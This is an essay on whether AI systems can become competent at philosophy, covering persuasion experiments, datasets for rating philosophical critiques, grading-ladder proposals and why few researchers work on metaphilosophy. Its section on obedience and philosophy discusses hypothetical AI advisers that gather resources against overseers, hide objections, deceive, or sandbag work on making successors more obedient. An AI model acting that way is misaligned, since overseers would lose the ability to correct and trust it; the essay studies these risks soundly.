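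Other people's AIs may also manipulate users. Shah was very unsure how to deal with deliberate attempts to corrupt people's values, but thought policy could change the incentives. Dai pointed out that an AI working for someone with simple goals would have the advantage, because its target is clear, while an AI protecting people who are unsure of their values has to work out which changes of mind count as damage.

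Experiments show that current methods can make AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' effect on opinions by up to 51%, and different instructions increased it by up to 27%. These methods had a larger effect than model size or tailoring arguments to the individual. Where they made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

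The experiments measured political opinions, using models instructed to persuade. They can't show how years of work with an adviser that tries to be fair would affect a council's ethics. But they do show that a persuasive report isn't necessarily accurate, and that developers can make a model more persuasive without making what it says more accurate.

The council could take one precaution without any theory of manipulation. It could split into two groups, give each the same report with a different opening, and have them vote before the groups talked to each other. If the votes differed sharply, the members would know that the presentation was influencing them and that they had not yet settled the question. The test would miss any influence common to both versions.

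### When obedience and good philosophy conflict

In December 2025 Dai raised a deeper problem for deferral. Apart from a lasting pause in AI development, his main hope had been AI that was both aligned with people and very good at philosophy, but he had come to think these two aims might conflict.

Philosophers have not settled what values are, so an AI that reasons well should be uncertain too. If moral realism is right, and some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, the AI should perhaps follow the moral truth when its overseers depart from it. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after ideal reflection, the AI's own values might differ from those of any human. An AI that took these possibilities seriously could not be certain that it ought to serve people. Dai thinks a competent person in its position would gather resources, avoid moral disasters and keep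 her options open until ethics was clearer, and he sees no reason why a competent AI would do otherwise.

Training the AI to be certain that it should serve people might damage its philosophical reasoning. It might come to insist that morality is only a matter of preference, since that view fits obedience best. It might profess uncertainty about ethics but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Corrigibility creates a similar problem, because an AI more competent than its overseers would often have to accept corrections it could see were wrong. Dai assumes that the AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its behaviour, and he is unsure how much weight to give the argument.

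One reply proposed dividing the work among separate systems. One would do philosophical research without seeing itself as an agent that has to act on the results. Another would draw on that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions. Others would be tools that follow instructions and don't attempt philosophy. The council's philosophy system could then report that nobody should obey the council without this giving it a motive to disobey. The proposer thought some version of the conflict might remain.

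The planning system would probably need some philosophical competence, because it would have to decide which findings were sound and how they applied to each case. Separation would still help, because the council could inspect the findings before they reached any system with the power to act.

Another commenter denied that a properly corrigible AI would face the conflict. Such an AI would value its relationship with its overseers as an end in itself, and as it became more competent it would get better at maintaining that relationship, even if this made it less efficient at other things. The commenter also said it would be "a huge win" if an early AI told people it might be wrong to do what they asked, as long as it didn't go on to ruin everything. An adviser that openly declined to draft the settlement rule would give the council useful information.

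An adviser that hid its objections would be far more dangerous than one that voiced them. For example, if the council asked it to help make the next generation of AIs more obedient and it concluded that this would be wrong, it could do careless work and present the result as its best effort instead of refusing.

Carlsmith notes a similar possibility, that an AI committed to honesty might decide on reflection that something else outweighs it and start deceiving people. This could happen even if the AI's reasoning were bad philosophy. His order of work depends on AIs working honestly to make later AIs safer, so a deceptive adviser would undermine the premise that people can correct early mistakes with AI help.

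In programming, the council might catch the adviser by giving it equally difficult tasks with different stated purposes and checking which programs worked. It could also commission two reports on population ethics with different stated purposes, but it would have no comparable way to check which report was worse.

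## Can AI become good at philosophy without a theory of philosophy?

An adviser might give the council a bad report on population ethics because it can't write a better one, or because it can but doesn't. The first would be a failure of what Carlsmith calls capability, and the second a failure of disposition. A theory of good philosophical reasoning would help with both, because developers could train an AI to follow it and then check whether it did. Without one, they have to rely on human examples, graders, and how well the AI does in verifiable domains, such as mathematics or forecasting, where people can check answers against a proof or an outcome.

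### Will the ability come by default?

Carlsmith's optimism about capability follows almost from the definition of superintelligence. An AI that is better than people at every intellectual task is better at philosophy, so it would know better than the council's members how they would extend their own idea of manipulation to an unfamiliar case. But the council needs help long before such an AI exists, and Carlsmith accepts that developers might need specialised data and a lot of laborious work to make AI good at philosophy early.

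In a reply to Carlsmith, Dai asked what would happen if AIs overtook people in most fields but lagged behind in philosophy, or did philosophy in a distorted way. He thought it would then be too late to stop. He later noticed one narrow way out. The AIs themselves might realise they were bad at philosophy and see why that was a reason to pause. He expects AIs to lack this self-knowledge by default, though giving it to them may be somewhat easier than making them good at philosophy.

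Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a more hopeful case in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). He argues that evolution never selected for true philosophical beliefs, since solving problems like Newcomb's didn't help people have more children. But it did give people a general ability to reason, which also works on philosophy. AI developers can aim at philosophical skill directly, so he expects them to do better than evolution did. He adds that progress could be fast because philosophy needs few physical experiments, and that a world with superintelligence would have an enormous amount of intellectual labour for inventing better training schemes.

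The evolutionary argument assumes that people already know the answers to some philosophical questions. One of Adelstein's examples, which few people would dispute, is that the universe is billions of years old, rather than five minutes old and made to look older. He also thinks philosophers plausibly know that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, is false. If he is right, the council can reject one of the two reports it was choosing between. A member who prefers that report will reply that Adelstein's confidence comes from the kind of judgement whose reliability is in doubt.

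He also considers whether an AI that can't feel pain could understand what is bad about it. He answers that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that if this isn't enough, people should create conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. The council would find the second suggestion hard to follow because it would first have to know which AIs are conscious, which is one of the questions it wanted help with.

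Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer the main questions of ethics correctly, and that AIs that fail would still probably get closer to the right answers than people do. His number doesn't conflict with the estimate of 30 to 40% for competence by default, because he allows for deliberate effort and sets no deadline. He admits that AIs only somewhat better than the best human philosophers would probably still lose most of the future's potential value, since today's philosophers are so far from agreeing.

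### Learning from human philosophers

A language model starts by learning to predict text, so it absorbs the philosophy that people have written down, both good and bad. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them and updating a hidden mental state, and explains why a model might learn only part of it this way. There are too few examples of people proposing new philosophical ideas, and the updating leaves almost no record. A published paper contains a philosopher's final argument, but usually doesn't describe how an objection made her give up the previous one.

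Developers would also struggle to tell when the imitation was good enough. A model could reproduce everything philosophers have written so far and still reach different conclusions than philosophers would after another thousand years of thought.

More examples of good philosophy might help, if they exist. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* pointed out that good philosophy might be plentiful but hard to find among the bad, or that people might be unable to tell which philosophy is good at all. Dai gave some credence to both. Developers could pay experts to search the literature, but the money would be wasted if the experts couldn't recognise good philosophy.

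After learning from text, models usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. In philosophy, this rewards arguments that look good to the raters. Dai told Carlsmith that human evaluations don't seem safe against superhuman optimisation, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose one in every thousand arguments that the adviser drafts is an error that would convince any rater. If the adviser drafts ten and submits the most convincing, there is only about a 1% chance that the batch contains such an error. If it drafts 10,000, the chance is

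1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The raters are just as careful in both cases. They become less reliable because the adviser searches harder.

Someone also has to choose the raters. Dai argues that philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that much of human philosophy must be wrong, including many ways of doing it. Developers therefore seem to have three options: impose their own tradition on everyone, have AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, or find some compromise. Dai finds none of these acceptable.

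A commenter in another discussion imagined two AIs explaining how to know whether something is true. One writes in the style of Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher who questioned whether language has stable meanings. The other recommends evidence and logic. Admirers of each style would call the other answer terrible philosophy. If the council includes members from both traditions, an adviser trained by raters from one will seem incompetent to members from the other.

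### Measuring philosophical skill

Researchers can measure some philosophical skill without knowing which conclusions are right. People who disagree about utilitarianism, for example, can often agree on which objections to it are good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this kind of agreement to build a test in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques, about half written by language models, of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety and other subjects. Experts rated each critique on criteria including its clarity, how central a point it attacked and how well the attack succeeded, then gave it an overall score from 0 to 1.

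One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad critique, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts scored it 0, 0 and 0.05, but Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. The same experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

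To compare models, Cooper and colleagues looked at pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that ranked a pair in the same order as the main human rater got no penalty. Otherwise its penalty was the difference between her two scores, so misordering an excellent critique and a hopeless one added more than misordering two of similar quality. Random ranking had an average penalty of 0.173, while the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080.

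Newer and larger models generally did better, which supports Adelstein's hope that philosophical skill will improve along with general ability. But "thinking" modes, in which models reason at length before answering, helped some models only slightly and hurt others. Claude Sonnet 4's penalty, for instance, rose from 0.098 to 0.112 with thinking. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training doesn't carry over to questions without checkable answers.

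All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. The ranking mostly measures agreement with one person, since Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques and her colleagues far fewer. A model could even do well by picking up on style, because long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and those by models were disproportionately weak. So the scores suggest that AI can often recognise what one careful expert considers a good objection, but they are weaker evidence that it can recognise a good objection the expert would have missed.

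Tests on Newcomb-like problems have a different limitation, which is that a model could correctly describe the arguments for one box and for two boxes, and developers would still not know whether its own preference was right. Oesterheld and others published a dataset of these problems in 2024, and Cooper and colleagues group it with tests in which models are asked what a theory recommends or which approach they prefer. Adelstein's rough overall impression is that current models give better philosophical answers than most undergraduates but worse ones than doctoral students and professional philosophers.

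### Letting each generation grade the next

Adelstein proposes an "escalating ladder" to get AIs beyond human level at philosophy. Human philosophers design tests and grade a group of AIs on how well they reason. Developers modify the AIs to do better, until the AIs are more competent than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. The graders are supposed to reward skill whether or not they agree with the conclusion, so a utilitarian should give high marks to a brilliant defence of absolute duties. If developers train several AIs at each stage and the AIs all reach the same conclusion, Adelstein would take that as a sign that it is true.

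The ladder works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Adelstein thinks people generally can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, who shaped modern population ethics, was doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. But most readers come to Parfit already knowing what other philosophers think of him. A fairer test would give them an unsigned paper by an unknown philosopher.

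The ability to produce something can also improve faster than the ability to judge it. After AI had become much better at drawing hands, Dai showed four leading models of the time a picture with eight fingers in it. Three counted ten and the fourth counted twelve.

Even a small failure rate builds up over many rounds. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of not rewarding any persuasive error, independently of the other rounds. The chance that all eight rounds of a ladder are clean is

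0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

For a 95% chance that all eight rounds are free of errors, each would have to be about 99.4% reliable. A more skilled generation might catch some of its predecessors' mistakes, which would improve these odds. But an AI that was graded highly for an error is poorly equipped to notice the same error in its successor. Human philosophers couldn't easily catch such errors either, because after a few rounds the work would be well above their level.

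Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this kind of recursive evaluation works well enough. They also discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. The ladder could easily do this. Adelstein wants graders to be as neutral as possible, but he lets them treat a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, as evidence of bad reasoning. Graders in 1600 might have marked down an argument against slavery on the same grounds.

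Adelstein also raises the possibility that the ideal Kantian, who bases ethics on duty, is neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. If so, ladders could extend indefinitely in different directions. The council would receive two excellent reports recommending opposite settlement rules, and every grader would give both full marks.

In the closest experiment to a ladder so far, a single model graded its own arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) started from 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program had confirmed that no action in any of them could fulfil both competing duties. A small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the eight in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged best. The researchers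 hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also learn to judge well.

| What the researchers measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed when the options on ambiguous moral questions swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Fables for which the model picked the right moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever side that was | 45.3% | 44.0% |
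| Accepted the framing of a request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |

The model became more consistent without becoming better at moral judgement. It also wrote more confidently, using "must" and "should" much more often. A council that tested its adviser only by asking the same question in two ways would have concluded that the training had worked.

The training did not produce a better grader either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the model compare 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with human ratings about 82% of the time in each case. But the share it left undecided, because it called a tie or changed its choice when the arguments swapped places, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. A larger model that had not been part of the training left only 10.7% undecided. But it agreed with people on 80.4% of the pairs it decided,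 barely more than the untrained small model's 78.5%.

This is evidence against the ladder, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers trained one small model, ran each version of the training once, and never had one generation of model grade a more capable one. Choosing the moral of a fable is also a limited test of ethics. The human ratings came from crowdworkers, so a grader with better judgement than theirs would have scored worse on this measure.

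### Choosing ways of reasoning by their results

Adelstein describes a plan that he considers arguably the most promising and credits to Carl Shulman, who studies the future of advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One constitution might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general principles. The developers would score all the AIs in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then ask the winners the philosophical questions. They might also combine the answers of several high scorers so that the oddities of one constitution couldn't ruin the future.

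Shulman defended a related idea to Dai in 2023. Dai worried that human raters were a weak point that superintelligent AIs would learn to exploit. Shulman answered that science and prediction markets already correct their own errors, though imperfectly. He argued that aligned AI could make such processes far cheaper and apply them to every kind of question, including philosophical ones. These processes would include cross-examination, consistency checks and forecasting records. He expected beliefs to converge strongly if people could make them work. Dai said he hadn't seen enough detail to judge, and doubted that the same methods would suit both science and philosophy.

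Another participant in the discussion suggested that intelligence and careful thinking explained why Dai himself was good at both cryptography and philosophy. Dai replied that people can't survive in computer security without being intelligent and careful, yet most of them seemed to him not to be particularly good philosophers. He suspected that philosophy also required something else, perhaps good philosophical intuitions, but had little idea how to break that down. His impression is weak evidence, because most security experts have never tried hard to be good at philosophy. Williamson, who regards philosophy as one science among others, would expect more of the security experts' skill to transfer to philosophy.

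Developers can score AI's work most clearly in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. Cooper and colleagues observed in 2025 that models trained to reason at length had made rapid progress in mathematics and coding, where developers can check the answers.

Forecasting is closer to philosophy, since forecasters often have to weigh conflicting considerations without formal rules. But the outcomes they forecast eventually become known, and a developer can then find out which habits of reasoning worked. Carlsmith notes that this needn't take decades, because developers can grade short-range forecasts or ones made long ago. No later outcome will settle the question about the fuller galaxy.

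The council could study how ethical opinion changes over time and where it settles. But Carlsmith points out that this is a different question from whether people have settled on the right view.

Constitutions that differ only on unverifiable questions are also hard to tell apart under Shulman's plan. Suppose two AIs reason identically about mathematics and forecasting, but one counts people's intuitions about huge populations as moral evidence and the other ignores them. Their scores will be equal, yet they may give the council opposite advice. A supporter could answer that the rules are connected. Human hunches about very large numbers often go wrong in mathematics, so an AI that distrusts them might score higher there and be right to distrust them in ethics too. That may be true, but whether a moral intuition resembles a mathematical hunch is itself a philosophical question, and comparing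 the scores doesn't settle it.

Adelstein acknowledges part of this difficulty. He suggests that success in verifiable domains may mostly come from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent AIs would at least be free of standard human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. But philosophers disagree about whether common intuitions about huge populations come from that bias or from sound moral judgement.

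Finally, Adelstein suggests combining several methods and trusting them where they converge. How much agreement is worth depends on how independent the AIs are. Suppose five AIs each have an 80% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 99.9%

If the AIs learned from the same writing and always give the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence, so the chance is still 80%. Real AIs would be somewhere in between. Developers could estimate where by counting how often the AIs make the same mistake in domains where answers can be checked, though that might underestimate how often they share mistakes in ethics, where they have only human writing to learn from.

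### Getting an AI to use the ability

Carlsmith worries more about disposition partly because people may want AIs to reason in distinctively human ways. He thinks different alien species would plausibly converge on similar ways of predicting whether a new technology was safe, because there are facts to get right. Ethics may not have a single correct method. In that case, an AI wouldn't necessarily come to do ethics the human way as it got smarter, and teaching it ethics would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics.

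He gives the example of an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that largely overlaps with honesty, and extends it to new cases by slightly inhuman reasoning. Nobody would notice the difference in everyday matters, but it would show up in unusual cases, where the council most needs the adviser's philosophy.

A habit that an AI learns in training may also be limited to one role. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model, it changed its answers to moral questions less often when the options swapped places. But when it judged pairs of arguments written by people, it contradicted itself on 38.5% of the pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The researchers could count these contradictions, but nobody could count manipulation in the same way, because people don't agree on which opening for the report on fuller galaxies would be manipulative.

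### Work that can begin now

Carlsmith lists seven kinds of work that could help with capability or disposition, and thinks people can make real progress today. The kinds of work differ in how much they depend on AI that doesn't exist yet.

Developers can collect excellent examples of human philosophy and train models on them without waiting for better AI. Carlsmith especially wants examples of people extending a concept to a new case while making a real decision, which academic papers rarely contain. One example would be a hospital ethics committee working out whether a doctor pressured a patient. Developers can also keep training models in related skills. He mentions the analytical reasoning of lawyers, the calibration of good forecasters, a poet's sensitivity to language, logic, and mathematics. The poor results from thinking modes are a reason to doubt that training in mathematics alone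 will be enough.

Developers can also have the best available human evaluators grade philosophical reasoning, including reasoning the evaluators could not have produced themselves. This takes surprisingly little time. Cooper and colleagues found that rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, one person could rate 951 critiques in about 160 hours. Hiring raters from several philosophical traditions would cost more, but it would show how much the scores depend on the rater, which bears on Dai's worry about imposing a single tradition.

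Carlsmith also wants researchers to study, in a safely contained environment, how AIs behave when they reflect on their own ethics, and perhaps when they modify themselves. Researchers could start simply, by giving many copies of a current model the same arguments about population ethics in different orders and letting each copy reflect for a long time. If the order determined the copies' conclusions, the council would know not to put much trust in any one copy. This experiment could show that a method of reflection is unstable, though a stable method might still be wrong.

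Transparency tools, which help people see how an AI reaches its conclusions, are already useful but far from complete. They might someday show whether the adviser chose an argument because it was sound or because the council would like it.

Researchers have also begun work on scalable oversight, which includes debate and iterated amplification, but people need it most when AIs do philosophy that no human can evaluate. Dai told Carlsmith that the public results so far seemed underwhelming and that philosophy posed special difficulties for these methods. Researchers can now test the methods only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

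The last item on Carlsmith's list is to get AI help with all the others. He expects the most from AIs that can automate experimental safety research, which could then improve the tools for judging philosophical work. Until people can tell whether an AI's philosophical help is good, the safest tasks to give it are ones whose results they can check, such as finding contradictions in a long report.

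Developers could also start working toward the self-knowledge that Dai hopes for by having a model rate Cooper's critiques and predict which of its ratings the experts would reject. A model that gave the bad objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument a score of 0.9, but flagged that score as one of its least reliable, would be much safer to consult than one that gave the same score and expressed high confidence in it.

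## Why few researchers work on metaphilosophy

Some of the work on Carlsmith's list needs people more than it needs better AI, but few people are doing it. Even fewer are looking for a general theory of good philosophical reasoning. When Dai wrote *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* in 2023, he knew of almost nobody else who was interested in the subject or in making sure AIs would be good at philosophy. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had brought up the subject.

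Dai came to metaphilosophy by asking where each subject that interested him came from. At ten he liked science, and at fifteen he discovered that philosophers study the scientific method. At twenty he thought probability theory might explain why the method works, but he ran into unsolved puzzles, such as what a person should believe if there may be exact copies of her. He looked for the basis of probability in decision theory, got stuck there too, and at thirty-five began to ask what people are doing when they invent a decision theory. By forty-five he had made little progress on that question by himself, and he started to wonder why so few others were working on it.

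He guessed that each step had left behind 90 to 99% of his fellow travellers. There are four steps from science to metaphilosophy. If ten million people start with a serious interest in science and each step loses 90% of them, the number who reach the end is

10,000,000 × 0.1⁴ = 1,000

If each step loses 99%, it is

10,000,000 × 0.01⁴ = 0.1

Dai's guess is therefore compatible with a small academic field or with nobody at all.

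Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy graduate student who later worked at OpenAI, thought many more people had taken this path than Dai supposed. He estimated that out of roughly ten thousand who start each year, a few hundred become graduate students in philosophy. At 300 a year, that is 9,000 people over thirty years. But in his experience, they decide they will never answer all the questions and settle for good publications in some subfield. If he is right, many people get most of the way along this path but stop near the end.

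Some researchers may have had good reasons to stop. One reader thought Dai was wrong to look for the source of probability in decision theory, which is more complicated than probability because it also involves the value of outcomes.

### Four people with other plans

Dai had a better idea of why AI safety researchers were not joining him, because he had talked to some of them in private. He described four without naming them. One was fairly confident that the first AI with general human-level ability would gain a big lead over its rivals. If aligned, it could quickly find a way to copy human minds into computers, and people could leave the philosophy to the copies. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy and was pretty sure it would work, but had been too busy to write it up. A third thought about metaphilosophy in the background while working on other things. The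 fourth was the acquaintance who considered metaphilosophy important and too neglected but was better suited to intent alignment.

If either of the first two is right, few people may need to work on metaphilosophy. But the plan to copy minds depends on one developer getting far ahead, and nobody can check the other idea because its inventor hasn't published it. Another reader asked Dai to get even a page of rough notes on it.

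The last person's reason is sound for an individual, but it can't explain why nobody works in a field. If a hundred researchers agree that two people should work on a subject, some of them must be relatively well suited to it, even if all of them are better at something else. If nobody takes it up, either they don't really agree that two people should, or nobody is coordinating them.

### Feedback and urgency

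Leahy doubted that there was anything to solve, but he also gave reasons for avoiding metaphilosophy that would apply even if there was. He thought the concept was so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem reaches it by definition. Dai had written that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy" and took this as a sign of its importance, but Leahy thought it suggested confusion.

Leahy also argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Physicists build particle accelerators to understand the foundations of matter, and he thought people who want to understand the foundations of philosophy should similarly do hard things in the world, such as founding institutions. He expected to clear up more of his own philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions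 this would clarify and who had succeeded that way before. Leahy answered that it had taught him about practical decisions and his own values, but he gave no example of anyone solving a philosophical problem by running a company.

In another participant's more modest version of the idea, people learn rules of thumb where they get feedback and then try them on philosophy. Betting is one source of such rules. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers developed this into an argument that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The participant thought reasoning becomes less reliable the further it gets from cases where people have tested the rules. Dai couldn't identify any tested rules behind his own ideas about probability and decisions.

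Weak feedback is a problem for metaphilosophy research, but it doesn't explain why so few people work on it. Most of philosophy has the same problem, yet Kokotajlo estimates that ten thousand people a year begin graduate study in philosophy.

The urgency of other work is a stronger explanation, at least among people who worry about AI. Leahy thought everyone would probably die without rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and he considered metaphilosophy "important, but not (as) urgent". He would not spend more than late nights and weekends on it. Dai replied that a lasting dystopia might be worse than extinction, and that metaphilosophy seemed the least likely to do harm of all the AI topics he could work on. Their disagreement is mainly about forecasts. It has little bearing on academic philosophers, most of whom were not responding to an AI emergency.

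### No field to join

A newcomer in 2023 would have found no research group, no journal on Dai's version of the subject, and no list of partial results to extend. One commenter thought Dai was responsible for this, since other people had built communities around equally unusual subjects by writing long introductions and even fiction about rationality, or by publishing a steady stream of small results on theoretical alignment. The commenter thought Dai might have gathered at least a small following if he had published regular progress reports over the previous ten years. Someone else recommended regular retreats, which had worked well for them as a way to find people to form a research group with.

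Dai had considered starting a prize or a grant programme with his own money. He held back partly out of inertia and unfamiliarity, and partly because he feared attracting people who don't think carefully enough. He also thought paying people to take an idea seriously might suggest that it couldn't attract attention on its merits. He later added that members of a movement to solve such problems could come to depend on having good solutions for their identity, livelihood and status, when the problems might not be solvable in time. His caution is consistent with his view that people are overconfident about philosophy, but it also helps keep the field small.

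In 2024 other people tried offering prizes. AI Impacts' *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the competition drew 90 entries. The top four authors received $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000, and ten runners-up received $500 each. Thane Ruthenis won second prize for the tentative algorithm for philosophy.

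The prize money came to about $280 per entry, so most entrants probably cared about more than the payment. This suggests people will write about the subject when asked. But the competition also covered wisdom in general, and writing a short essay is a much smaller commitment than changing careers. One winner, Chris Leong, wrote below AI Impacts' announcement that he would run a related project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers.

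Linh Chi Nguyen, a judge who studies how AIs make decisions, thought that both of the highest-placed entries deserved top prizes, but even she had reservations about such foundational, conceptual research because its "path to impact is relatively long". A researcher who wants a grant or a job can expect the same objection from people who care less about the subject than she does.

### What academic philosophers work on

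Dai expected a steady stream of academics to move toward metaphilosophy as they found their own problems too hard. When he asked the philosopher Simon Goldstein for examples, Goldstein didn't know of specific cases, but said that people commonly take up meta-ethics, which studies the nature of moral claims, after getting frustrated with questions about what is right. Goldstein also mentioned growing interest in the methods of metaphysics and in "conceptual engineering", the study of how to improve concepts. Another academic said that many philosophers become more interested in methodology as they gain experience and notice deep disagreements about which work is good, and had recently written a paper on the methods of one subfield for roughly that reason.

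Metaphilosophy in the broad sense isn't especially neglected, but Dai could not find a field that tries to understand all philosophical reasoning in a unified way, including the reasoning that philosophers use in meta-ethics and in metaphilosophy itself. When he asked about interest in making future AIs good at philosophy, Goldstein's only example was the end of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

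Narrower work is better for an academic career than metaphilosophy. A philosopher can publish a paper on one argument about moral claims, and her department can judge it, but hardly anyone could referee a general theory of good philosophical reasoning. Kokotajlo says the job market also rewards dogmatism, and philosophers committed to their own solutions have less reason to ask whether their methods work.

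This second reason is easy to exaggerate. The other academic told Dai that philosophers often give up on projects when the problems pile up, but that nobody wants to publish a paper that only retracts earlier claims, and few people would read one. An outsider who reads only the journals will therefore think philosophers are more stubborn than they are. Some philosophers do change their minds publicly. Hilary Putnam, one of the most influential philosophers of the late twentieth century, was famous for changing his mind on basic questions, and Wesley Salmon abandoned his well-known theory of causal explanation when another philosopher found counterexamples. Philosophers who gave up one theory usually moved to another rather than to metaphilosophy, which also counts against Dai's expectation.

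### Pay and demand

In October 2025 Dai asked Toby Ord why so few philosophers work on AI alignment. Ord answered that about 99% of academic philosophers have never heard of the possibility and would be unlikely to leave their own subjects if they had. It usually takes hours of conversation to have even a chance of persuading someone to change their life's work. Perhaps 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Some of them had not seen Dai's list of relevant philosophical problems, and others were not convinced that these were the best things for them to work on. Ord thought they also lacked credible signals that anyone would use the results. An author who wanted to influence how companies deploy AI would have to meet the right people and persuade them to take the work seriously.

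Ord, for example, divided his research about equally between trends in AI progress and philosophical work on the long-run future. The work on AI trends had a larger audience, and it was easier to show progress in it. He suspected that the philosophical work was generally more important, and that demand for research did not match its importance very well.

In a 2024 discussion, a commenter told Dai that money and social approval were pushing promising people into experimental work on AI systems, and that less conventional work required financial security and a disregard for status. Since then, AI companies have begun paying philosophers well. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* (2026) reports six-figure salaries. The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), summarising an article in *The Economist*, adds that some students receive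 offers before they graduate.

The best public count of philosophers working with AI organisations is Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026). In July 2026 it listed five philosophers who worked at Anthropic or were about to join, and five at Google DeepMind, where it said there were probably others. Readers added more than a dozen people at these and other organisations, though one of them models chip designs. A doctoral student in AI ethics wrote that most of the jobs he saw at AI companies required programming experience he didn't have.

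It is harder to count the philosophers at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that the company used hundreds of moral philosophers when it designed rules for ChatGPT. But Liang reports in *Why Big AI is hiring philosophers to tackle the ethics gap* that OpenAI treats safety largely as an engineering challenge. Both could be true if OpenAI consulted the philosophers only briefly.

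Daily Nous doesn't describe anyone's job as metaphilosophy. Harvey Lederman, for example, was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". The closest work is some consulting for AI firms that the philosopher Samuel Elgin describes in a comment. He gives a program a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points of its argument, and writes a report on how well it reasoned. Companies evidently will pay for judgements about philosophical reasoning, but they have shown much less interest in a theory of what makes those judgements correct.

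Low pay can't be the whole explanation in 2026. Companies have attracted philosophers, but they mostly hire them to work on questions other than metaphilosophy.

Another reason so few researchers work on metaphilosophy is that AI safety is itself a small field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means about 300 people, a subject that attracted 1% of them would have three researchers.

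### Problems that leaders can't see

Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers working on AI alignment, but when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do so, he felt bad without knowing why. He explains the feeling in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Company leaders and policymakers can easily understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, until the problem appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead without a solution. Dai realised that he wanted philosophers to work on the illegible problems, and above all to make them legible.

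Suppose an AI sometimes ignores orders to stop, and researchers need ten years to fix this. The AI also reasons badly about ethics, which would take twenty years to fix, but the developer's leaders don't understand that problem. They deploy the AI in year ten, when the first problem is fixed but the work on ethics is only half done. If more researchers join the work on the first problem and finish it in five years, the leaders deploy in year five, when the work on ethics is only a quarter done. If someone instead gets the leaders to understand the ethics problem, they wait until year twenty. This is why Dai thinks making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, and that work on highly legible problems can do harm.

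He adds that a problem leaders can't see is probably also hard for researchers and funders to see, so few people will work on it. Metaphilosophy is such a problem, because an AI adviser's poor philosophical judgement is much harder to see than its disobedience.

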